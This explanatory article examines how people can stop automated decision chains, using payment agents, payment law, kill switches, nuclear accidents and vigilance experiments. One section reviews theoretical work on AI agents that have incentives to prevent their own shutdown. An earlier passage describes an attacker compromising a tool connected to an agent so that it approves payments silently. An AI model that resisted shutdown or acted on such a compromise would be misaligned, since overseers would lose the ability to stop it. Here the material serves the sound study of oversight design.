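# Human intervention in automated decision chains: why decisions passed between machines are hard to stop

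## Automated decision chains and the places where a person can step in

In an automated decision chain, each system acts on the output of the one before it. Share trading, air defence, electricity supply and cloud computing depend on such chains, and companies now build them for office work. A handoff occurs when one system passes a decision, instruction or result to the next. People often claim that decisions passed between machines are harder to stop than decisions made by one machine, because a person may have no chance to review them before they take effect. Whether this is true depends on the chain's intervention points, which are the places where a person has the information, time, authority and technical means to change or stop what happens next.

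Many of the newer chains consist of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model and the software that runs it, which together pursue a task over several steps and act through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment interface. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide such a system into four parts: the model, which proposes actions; the "harness", the software that supplies the model with instructions, memory, tools and credentials (passwords or digital keys that let a program use an account or service); the environment in which the actions take effect; and the person or institution that delegates the authority to act. A person can halt one part and leave another running. For example, after a company shuts down the model, a credential in the harness may still work and a payment may still be in progress in the environment.

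### An invoice passes through four systems

In an invented but ordinary case, a company receives an invoice for €48,000 by email from a regular supplier, but a fraudster has altered the account number on it. A reading agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the account number. A checking agent compares the name and the amount with the purchase order, finds that they match, and labels the invoice "approved". A payment agent collects every approved invoice, writes a payment order for each and sends it to the company's bank using the company's credential. The bank's system checks the credential and the balance, and executes the transfer.

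None of the four systems broke down. The wrong account number went through because the checking agent never compared it with anything, and the payment agent treated "approved" as covering the whole invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security bodies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario with the same weakness. Other agents come to rely on a procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to that agent can then approve payments without triggering an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions came from a trusted agent.

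Suppose an accountant now finds the supplier's email odd and switches off the reading agent. No new invoices enter the chain, but the bank continues to process the order it already has. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that, in a similar hypothetical workflow, stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

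Payment law sets out fairly exactly when the accountant can cancel the payment. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a section of the state's commercial code, a cancellation takes effect only if it reaches the bank early enough to give it a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, the customer needs the bank's consent or a payment system rule that allows cancellation. If the bank has already sent its own order to another bank, it must cancel that order too, so the cancellation has to pass through each bank that has handled the payment. Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, only unauthorised payments and certain mistakes can still be cancelled, such as a duplicate or a payment to someone with no right to the money. The altered invoice might well count as such a mistake, but somebody would still have to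 recover the money from the fraudster.

The irreversible step in a chain is the first action that nobody can practically undo. Here, that step happens inside a bank's computer, which the company's own controls don't cover.

### The same chain with people in it

The company could instead place people along the chain. How much each person could do depends on two features of European payments. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that an instant transfer in euros must be able to reach the payee's account within ten seconds of initiation. Before sending the order, the payer's bank also checks the payee's name against the account number and gives the payer one of four results, which the European Central Bank lists as "match", "close match", "no match" or "other".

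| Where a person could look | What that person would see | How long that person would have |
|---|---|---|
| The mailbox, before the reading agent starts | The original invoice and the email around it | Until the due date, often days or weeks |
| An approval screen between the checking agent and the payment agent | The extracted fields and the label "approved"; the original only if the screen links to it | As long as the payment agent waits, up to the due date |
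| The bank's name check, before the order leaves | One of the four results | Until the person confirms or abandons the payment |
| A dashboard, after the order has left | An order with the status "sent" | Ten seconds at most for an instant transfer |
| The bank statement, the next morning | A completed payment | No time to stop it, only to try to recover the money |

Under European Union law, a payer generally loses the right to revoke an order once the payer's own bank has received it, so even the ten seconds in front of the dashboard offer less chance to intervene than they seem to. A slower type of transfer may leave more room to intervene in practice.

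The handoffs in a chain can also give people places to step in. If a single program had read the invoice and paid it in one operation, the company would have had no natural place for an approval screen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to put strict boundaries and controls on the handoffs between agents. They also advise providing for human control before, during and after a task, through mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing with a way to reverse the result.

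### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories, a classification it presented as already in common use. Human-in-the-loop weapons fire at a target only when a person orders them to. Human-on-the-loop weapons choose and attack targets by themselves, supervised by an operator "who can override the robots' actions". Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input or interaction.

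In an automated decision chain with a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. For example, a payment agent holds an invoice until somebody presses "approve". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches, perhaps on a dashboard, and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while the system is acting. An overnight payment run in an empty office comes close to this if nobody can access it from home.

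The boundary between the last two is less firm than their names suggest. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. It classed the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but cited doubts about the supervision there too. According to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, the operator had only half a second to override the system. A 2012 US Defense Department directive drew the boundary differently. Its term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a later briefing.

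The loop terms also do not specify how much a person's answer can affect the output. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the person as an "oracle", which in the theory of computation is something a program consults while it runs. They count a consultation as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the program is not enough on its own. They call the arrangement trivial monitoring if the person can only stop the process or let it finish, an endpoint action if the person makes one real choice and that choice is the output, and involved interaction if the person's answers shape the later work over repeated exchanges.

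By this test, an approval screen with only "pay" and "reject" buttons is trivial monitoring, although most companies would call it a human in the loop. If the screen showed the account number on the invoice beside the one in the supplier file, and the accountant had to choose which to use, the accountant would be performing an endpoint action. That version would also have exposed the fraud. Trivial monitoring can still prevent a loss, provided the person has some reason to press "reject".

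### Kill switch, circuit breaker and safe state

A kill switch lets an authorised person end a system's activity at once. CIR Magazine reported that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to keep an emergency shutdown so they can "pull the plug" on an agent. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough. According to Gulf News, the Centre added in its August guidance that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

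Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects to thinking of this as a switch. He compares an AI agent with an escalator, which has a red stop button. Anyone nearby can see the danger and may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. For a more complicated system, somebody must decide in advance who may stop what, and on what evidence. In the invoice chain, by contrast with the escalator, a bystander can't see that an account number is wrong, few employees may suspend payments, and a suspension leaves honest suppliers unpaid.

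A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed, without needing a person to act at that moment. For instance, it might halt payments when those to accounts the company has never used before exceed €100,000 in an hour. The single altered invoice would stay under that limit, but twenty like it would exceed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar measure for agents, with triggers that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

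Both mechanisms should leave the system in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm once it has stopped. The European Union's AI Act uses the term, but Perez points out that legal instruments rarely specify what counts as a safe state. For the invoice chain, a reasonable definition would be that no order is half sent, new invoices wait in a queue, and somebody has a list of the orders already at the bank. Without the list, staff who restart the chain could pay some suppliers twice.

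### What a real intervention point requires

A person can sit at every place in the table above and still be unable to stop the €48,000 payment, because an intervention point requires information, time, authority and means all at once. Perez draws a similar set of four dimensions from law: the technical possibility of interruption, the authority to interrupt, the evidence that justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He does not list time separately, although in a payment chain it is often the first thing to run out.

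A person can lack information even when they are present and have time to review a decision. Suppose the payment agent bundles 300 orders into one file for the finance director to approve. European rules let business customers opt out of the name check for orders submitted as a package, according to the law firm Bird & Bird and the scholar Grabowski. Danske Bank offers the opt-out to companies that want to keep sending payment files without interruption, but accepts no liability for losses if they take it. If the company has opted out, the director sees a total and the number of payments, without a "no match" warning beside the altered account.

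Lack of time is easiest to see at the dashboard. An employee there may have the right screen open and full authority to act, but still need more than ten seconds to read a line, doubt it and open the original invoice. Organisations tend to plan for slower responses. OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, which Gulf News cites as an example, is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is sensible for an investigation, but 180 instant transfers could go through one after another in that time. The acceptable delay can be calculated, and it differs from chain to chain.

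The person who sees a problem may lack the authority to act on it. The accountant who distrusts the email may work in purchasing, while only the treasurer can suspend payments. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore urged organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, Infosecurity Magazine reported. If the payment agent works through an outside service that starts transfers on the company's behalf, the company cannot revoke an order after consenting to its initiation, according to an answer from the European Banking Authority. The treasurer can then lose the power to stop a payment before the bank has received the order.

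Even when everything else is in place, the treasurer may lack the means to stop the payment. In New York, if a bank and its customer use a security procedure, a cancellation must also pass that procedure unless the bank agrees to waive it. Suppose the credential needed to pass it is stored inside the payment agent, and the treasurer began by switching the agent off. The treasurer now knows about the fraud, has a few minutes and holds full authority, but has no quick way to send a cancellation that the bank will recognise. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and this is one example of why.

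### The kinds of evidence

The claim that automated decision chains are harder to stop is a comparison, so the most useful evidence also covers an alternative, such as a single machine or an office of people doing the same work.

Theory can establish what follows from given delays, but not how long the delays are. For example, it can show that a person who needs a minute to act cannot stop a process that finishes in a second. Experiments on people who supervise machines can isolate a cause because the experimenter decides when the machine will be wrong, but they usually take place in simulations where no real money is at stake. Experiments on AI agents show what a particular model does with a particular harness on a particular task, and the results may not hold for the model's successor. Zhu and Cai list live permissions and changing interfaces among the things that such tests tend to miss.

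Accident investigations give the closest view of a real chain in operation. Investigators can often reconstruct events from logs and interviews, sometimes to the second, and can establish who knew what at the time. However, they study failures, so they seldom report on a chain that someone stopped in time. Counts of incidents cover far more cases in far less detail. Perez, for instance, had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. Such a count can show how often the reports describe a stop, and what seems to have been missing where they describe none, but it misses whatever the original reports left out.

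Records of stop mechanisms in use come mostly from the companies that built them. These records are good evidence that a mechanism exists and of the failures the company chose to disclose, but they rarely give the total number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Legal texts establish who must be able to stop a system and who may order a stop, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether the mechanism works.

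## Theory: when a person can and cannot stop a chain in time

### The timing condition

Stopping a chain takes time in four ways. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know what to stop, and obtain the authority to stop it. Then the stop has to take effect. A person can stop the chain only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to obtain authority + time to take effect < time to the irreversible step

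where both sides count from the moment of the error. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, builds his account of risk on the same interval. Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before an operator corrects it. A brake and steering wheel in a slow self-driving car, with an attentive person behind them, add real safety. At highway speed in dense traffic, with the driver looking elsewhere, he calls them "merely the illusion of control".

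Suppose the company with the invoice chain now has five programs that handle each invoice before the bank receives the order, and each takes 20 seconds. The step becomes irreversible when the bank receives the order, because the company generally can't revoke it afterwards. If the first program misreads the account number, the other four take 80 seconds, so the company has at most that long to react. If an employee needs 60 seconds to notice an alert, 120 to trace the fault and 180 to reach the treasurer, and the cancellation takes another 20, the whole response takes 380 seconds. The order would reach the bank five minutes before the cancellation went through. Giving the employee standing authority to stop payments would cut the response to 200 seconds, which is still longer than the 80 available.

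A veto window is a fixed delay before an action takes effect, during which a person may cancel it. It changes the other side of the inequality by giving the person more time. For example, the company could hold every finished order for ten minutes before sending it to the bank.

| Program that makes the error | Time left without a window | Time left with a ten-minute window | Margin over a 380-second response |
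|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 seconds | 680 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Second | 60 seconds | 660 seconds | 280 seconds |
| Third | 40 seconds | 640 seconds | 260 seconds |
| Fourth | 20 seconds | 620 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Fifth | None | 600 seconds | 220 seconds |

The ten-minute window gives a person time to catch a mistake by any of the five programs because it comes after the last of them. If it came at the mailbox, before the first program starts, the person would see the invoice before any program had read it and would have no program's mistake to catch.

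Average response times can mislead. If one response in ten takes fifteen minutes because the treasurer is in a meeting, a ten-minute window is too short in those cases, even if the table shows a comfortable margin. If an error occurs at seven in the evening and nobody reads alerts until eight the next morning, the window has to last more than thirteen hours.

The condition also implies that, on timing alone, chains are harder to stop than single machines only when their links run faster than a person can trace them. Each added link delays the irreversible step by the time the link takes to run, but it also adds a place where the fault might lie, so the employee needs longer to understand the problem. If a link runs for 20 seconds and takes 30 seconds to investigate, each extra link leaves the employee with 10 seconds less to spare. In a paper office where a file spends a day on each desk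 and a clerk can check a desk's work in an hour, each extra desk leaves the clerk with more time to spare.

### The workload condition

With a human in the loop, the system waits for an answer, so the timing condition takes care of itself. The limit is then the number of answers that people can give. Reviewers can keep up only if

actions per hour × review time per action ≤ reviewers' available time per hour

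A chain that produces 600 actions an hour, each needing 30 seconds of review, requires 18,000 seconds of a person's time every hour. One reviewer has 3,600 seconds, so the work takes five reviewers who never pause. If each reviewer takes ten minutes off every hour, the company needs six. If a software update then doubles the chain's output, the company needs twelve reviewers.

If the company has only four reviewers, they can review 480 actions an hour without a break, so the queue grows by 120 an hour. Under an approval step, 960 actions are waiting after an eight-hour day, which is two hours' work for the whole team. Under a ten-minute veto window, actions go ahead when their time runs out. The queue reaches ten minutes' worth of work, or 80 actions, after 40 minutes. From then on, if the reviewers take the oldest first, orders start to leave before anyone has looked at them. Suppliers will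 complain about the late payments that the approval step causes, but perhaps nobody will complain about the unreviewed payments that the veto window lets through.

The four reviewers could also make the condition hold again on paper by spending 24 seconds on each action, but if a proper review takes 30 seconds, they would no longer be reviewing the actions properly. The review time in the formula therefore has to be the time a proper review takes.

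A company can also send people only the actions that a program flags as risky. If it flags one in ten, reviewing 600 actions an hour takes half of one reviewer's time. But if the program flags only 80 percent of the bad payments, even perfect reviewers catch no more than 80 percent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can malfunction. The arithmetic is the same for one fast machine as for a chain. A chain needs more reviewers mainly if the company wants a review at every handoff, since without flagging, five approval points at 30 seconds each would need 25 reviewers instead of five.

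### How errors compound

Suppose each link in a chain is right 99 percent of the time, errors in different links are independent, and no later link corrects an earlier mistake. A chain of 20 links then produces a correct result about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20), and a chain of 100 links about 37 percent of the time. For a 20-link chain to be right 99 percent of the time, each link would have to be right about 99.95 percent of the time.

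Reid and colleagues point to long-horizon planning by AI agents as a case where this matters. A mistake in software often shows up quickly because the program fails to run. A plan has no such test, and an early error carries through every later step.

The same calculation applies to people. Twenty clerks who each make a mistake in one file out of a hundred would also spoil 18 percent of the files, but they work slowly. If an automated chain completes 600 jobs an hour and gets 82 percent of them right, a person who takes an hour to notice the pattern has about 109 wrong results to correct.

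The most doubtful assumption is that the links fail independently. If all 20 links run on the same AI model, they may fail on the same inputs. The average result can then be better than 82 percent, because the errors fall on fewer jobs, but a link meant to check the others becomes useless on the jobs where it is needed. Scharre notes that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every copy, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for a single event that defeats several safeguards that seemed separate. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

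### Complex systems with little slack

In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why people fail to stop a spreading fault. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts that seem unrelated affect one another in ways that nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly reaches the next because there is little slack between them. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and the operators have no time to work out what is happening.

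His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Scharre retells from the book. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor then shut itself down. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

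In terms of the timing condition, the operators, whose control room had some 2,000 alarms, had no trouble noticing the problem. Nearly all the delay came from trying to understand it, and some of what they did in the meantime turned out to be wrong. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers had a similar difficulty in 1970. The astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but it took 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to their source. A company that measures only how quickly its staff respond to alerts leaves out the time they spend understanding the problem, which is the longer part of the response.

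From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies, which run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to constant training, overlapping checks and a flexible use of rank. On a carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew who sees a danger may suspend flight operations without first asking a superior, so no time is lost obtaining authority. Perrow had thought such a solution unavailable because complexity calls for decisions by the people nearest the problem, tight coupling calls for central command, and he believed an organisation could not have both. The Berkeley group replied that good crews switch between the two as the pace of operations changes.

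The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow claims only that accidents will happen eventually. A carrier with a clean record may be well run, or it may not have operated long enough to have an accident. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found more close calls than the optimists' theory predicted. Scharre agrees with Perrow that accidents are inevitable, though he grants that nuclear power and space travel became much safer after the 1970s.

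The carrier's advantages come from its people, and for automated decision chains this is what matters most about it. Experienced crew members on deck know the work by sight and can slow it down. A payment chain that runs overnight has no such crew, so its owner can't simply copy the method. But the owner does choose how tightly to couple the chain. In the invoice example, somebody deliberately built in slack by adding a ten-minute veto window, which delays every supplier's payment by ten minutes.

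### The two booksellers

A chain has feedback when its output returns as an input. Two sellers on Amazon produced a clear and harmless case in 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in a blog post on 22 April (Gregory, 2011, *The Genetics of Book Price Design*). A researcher in his laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

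In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen recounts how he watched the book's page and worked out the sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, "bordeebook". Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be barely the cheapest. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and was charging enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

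Each rule is sensible if the rival's price stays fixed. Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. The price grows without limit if this product is greater than one and shrinks towards zero if it is less than one. On the second day that Eisen watched, bordeebook asked $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same rate would bring the price to $23.7 million, which matches its actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

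A person had plenty of time to stop this. If the spiral began at about $135, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach its peak. The price multiplied by a little over five each week, so someone who checked every Monday would have found a $135 book at about $700 and could have corrected it, but apparently nobody checked. Either seller could have ended the spiral alone by changing one number, and a maximum price in either program would have stopped it without anyone watching. In the timing condition, the time to notice was very long, while the other three times were probably short.

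Eisen could see the prices but not the programs, so the sellers' motives are his inference. The multipliers are not in doubt, because they predicted the prices to the fifth significant digit. The case counts against the idea that chains are hard to stop because machines are fast, since these two programs acted about once a day.

Inattention isn't unique to automated decisions either. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez contrasts the simple stop button with the controls of an AI agent, but even a simple button works only if someone presses it.

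### The flash war argument

In war, a feedback loop between machines may not end harmlessly, and there may be no owner willing to correct it. Scharre starts from the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Competing trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Because competitors keep their programs secret, nobody could have tested in advance how the programs would interact. Rival armed forces would have the same secrecy and the same reasons to automate, and could fall into a similar spiral. Regulators can halt trading for everyone at once, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". In a later article for Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre called the result a "flash war".

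Even without a common halt, each side can switch off its own weapons, just as either bookseller could have reset a price. But while the bookseller who stopped lost nothing, a force that stops while its rival continues may lose its ships. A commander may therefore meet all four parts of the timing condition and still decide not to use the switch.

Asking the other side whether an alarm is real doesn't reliably help. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five. Moscow had a hotline to Washington, Scharre notes, but an American denial would have been worthless, since an attacker would have denied it too. Petrov stopped the chain himself, using knowledge from outside the warning system.

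RAND, an American research institution, ran a war game on these questions and reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. If handing control to a machine shows commitment, taking it back may look like weakness, which gives a government another reason not to intervene. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

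A war game shows how a group of players behaved under one set of rules. It can't show how likely the outcome is, and RAND describes the work as exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. The argument also applies only where the speed of decisions sets the pace of fighting, as it might in a cyber conflict or an exchange of fire at short range. Where forces take days to arrive, commanders have those days to talk, regardless of what their software does.

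Governments could also provide part of the missing means of stopping a chain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, and cites the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Such agreements could set expectations in advance, but neither would give anyone the power to stop both sides.

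Companies face a milder version of the problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In the second kind, no organisation can act on the whole system alone. But before companies connect their agents, they can sign a contract to halt them jointly, and a court can enforce it.

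### Agents with a reason to avoid interruption

A separate body of theory covers systems that pursue a goal and can affect their own off switch. If being stopped means that such a system achieves less, then actions that prevent a stop score better by its own measure. Theorists say that the system "prefers" to keep running, meaning only that it would choose the options that let it do so. The machines in the examples so far had no such incentive. Perez credits engineers with real progress on resistance to being stopped but finds no robust solution yet. Three results define the problem, and each depends on its assumptions.

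Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions change the task by reducing the robot's reward for going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though interruptions would never happen.

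They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property under suitable conditions. It updates its estimate of an action by assuming that the best available action comes next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate for the action before it. Another method, Sarsa, lacks the property because it learns from whatever action actually came next, including a forced one, but they also showed how to modify it. The proofs assume that the agent keeps exploring indefinitely and that interruptions leave it enough undisturbed experience to learn from. They cover only what the agent eventually learns, so they don't guarantee how it behaves while it is still learning.

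In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell instead modeled an agent that is uncertain about what people want. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. A robot that aims to benefit the person therefore does better by 4, on average, if it leaves the switch working and lets the person decide than if it acts at once.

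The robot gains less from waiting when the assumptions are weakened. If the person judges wrongly a fraction q of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, and once q exceeds 0.4 the robot does better by acting without asking. If the robot is already certain that the action is good, it gains nothing from waiting, even if the person judges perfectly. The basic game also assumes that delay does not reduce the payoff. In the example, a delay that reduced it by more than 4 would remove the robot's reason to wait, so the result is least reassuring for the fast chains where people worry most about stopping.

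Elliott Thornley's results in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) are less encouraging. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy conditions that seem innocuous. Such agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, because it gives more weight to what it could do later if it kept running. One of the conditions is completeness, which roughly means that the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal. In related work, Thornley proposes dropping this condition so that an agent has no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, and therefore no reason to sacrifice anything for either. The theorems cover agents with preferences of a particular form, and experiments are needed to determine whether any AI model has such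 preferences.

These three results each concern a single agent and its switch. In a chain, a stop can fail even when no agent has a reason to resist it. Engineers commonly write programs to try again or call a backup copy when another program doesn't answer. If the accountant switches off the checking agent, the payment agent may treat the silence as an ordinary breakdown and send the invoice to the backup. The retry rule is useful and works as its designers intended. To make the stop work, they have to give the programs a way to tell a deliberate stop from a fault.

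### When a machine does the stopping

The timing condition limits people more than programs. A program can check an account number against a supplier file in milliseconds and hold the payment before the next link starts, and no employee could act that fast. The reactor at Three Mile Island automatically stopped its chain reaction within 13 seconds, before its operators could have known what was wrong. In the invoice chain, one extra comparison by the checking agent would have stopped that particular fraud without the accountant, the treasurer or the veto window.

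A slow human check can also do harm. Scharre, who argues for keeping people involved in decisions to fire, concedes this and gives an example from chess. A person and a computer working together could beat a computer alone when they had time to think. In fast games, with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. He compares this with defence against a mass rocket attack, which could easily overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. The rockets could land while the defence waited for approval.

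Even without such pressure, reviewers block some correct actions as well as wrong ones. In the earlier example of 600 actions an hour, if 1 percent are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those but mistakenly block 2 percent of the correct ones, they prevent about five errors an hour and block about twelve correct actions. Even before counting the reviewers' wages, the review is worth having only if an error costs more than about two and a half times as much as a wrongly blocked action. That might easily be true of payments to fraudsters, but it probably isn't true of routine stock orders.

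Automatic stops have the opposite weakness, because a program checks only what its designers thought to measure. Petrov doubted the alarm because nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and a program was unlikely to include that check. But a program can halt the chain in time and leave the judgement to a person. Once a payment run has stopped with its orders in a queue, the finance director can take an hour to understand the fault, because nothing irreversible happens in that hour.

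That division of labour depends on the system having a safe state. The reactor at Three Mile Island had automatically stopped its chain reaction, but the core still produced heat and needed water. The operators still had limited time to act, and the damage happened because they could not work out what was wrong in time. An aircraft in flight has the same problem, since somebody or something has to keep flying it while the crew find out what went wrong.

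## Experiments on people who supervise machines

To apply the timing condition, a company has to know how long people take to notice and understand a fault, and how often they miss it. Psychologists have measured both in laboratories since the 1940s. Early participants watched dials, and later ones supervised simulated aircraft and self-driving cars. Researchers now run similar experiments on people who supervise AI agents.

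### Watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more targets the longer they were on duty. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, to study the problem. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he describes a test with a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step each second, but 12 times in every half hour it jumped two steps instead. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each half hour after that.

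Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. Participants largely kept up their early performance if they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, or if he told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

Later researchers confirmed the decline many times but disagree about its cause. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995), by See, Howe and colleagues, pooled 42 studies and found that people can become worse at telling a signal from the background. Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed this in a 2016 review, *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*. They argued that false alarms in such tasks are so rare that the usual statistics can make a growing reluctance to respond look like a loss of perception. McCarley and Yamani separated the explanations by varying how visible the signals were. Their paper,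 *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), reports some evidence that people became more reluctant to respond, lapsed in attention more often, and perceived the signals less well. A rest may help with lapses, but someone who has stopped expecting faults probably needs a reminder that they occur.

Faults in a well-run chain are much rarer than 12 in half an hour, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Experimenters need enough faults to count, so most studies of supervision use fault rates far above those of a working company. These studies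 probably overstate how well people catch faults at work.

### When the aid is wrong

Companies usually install software to monitor raw data instead of asking an employee to watch it for hours. This creates a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working. Bainbridge cited the vigilance research as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't do this for more than about half an hour. The operator also has to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, often the hardest part of the task, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

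Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the monitoring part of this argument in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. Participants who only watched the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the misses came largely from how people divided their attention. An accountant who supervises a payment agent between other duties is in the same position as the participants who caught about a third.

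*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added a comparison with people who had no automated aid. In the experiment, 80 students flew a simulator, half of them with an aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it responded 59 percent of the time, while students who had only the gauges responded to the same events 97 percent of the time. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

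These figures give a rough idea of how many events an aid must flag to be better than no aid. Suppose people respond to every event the aid flags and to 59 percent of those it misses. If the aid flags a share f of all events, people respond to f + 0.59(1 − f) of them. This exceeds the 97 percent they respond to without an aid only if f is above about 93 percent, so an aid that misses one event in ten would be worse than none. The comparison applies only where people could do the monitoring themselves, which they may not be able to do in a chain that makes 600 payments an hour.

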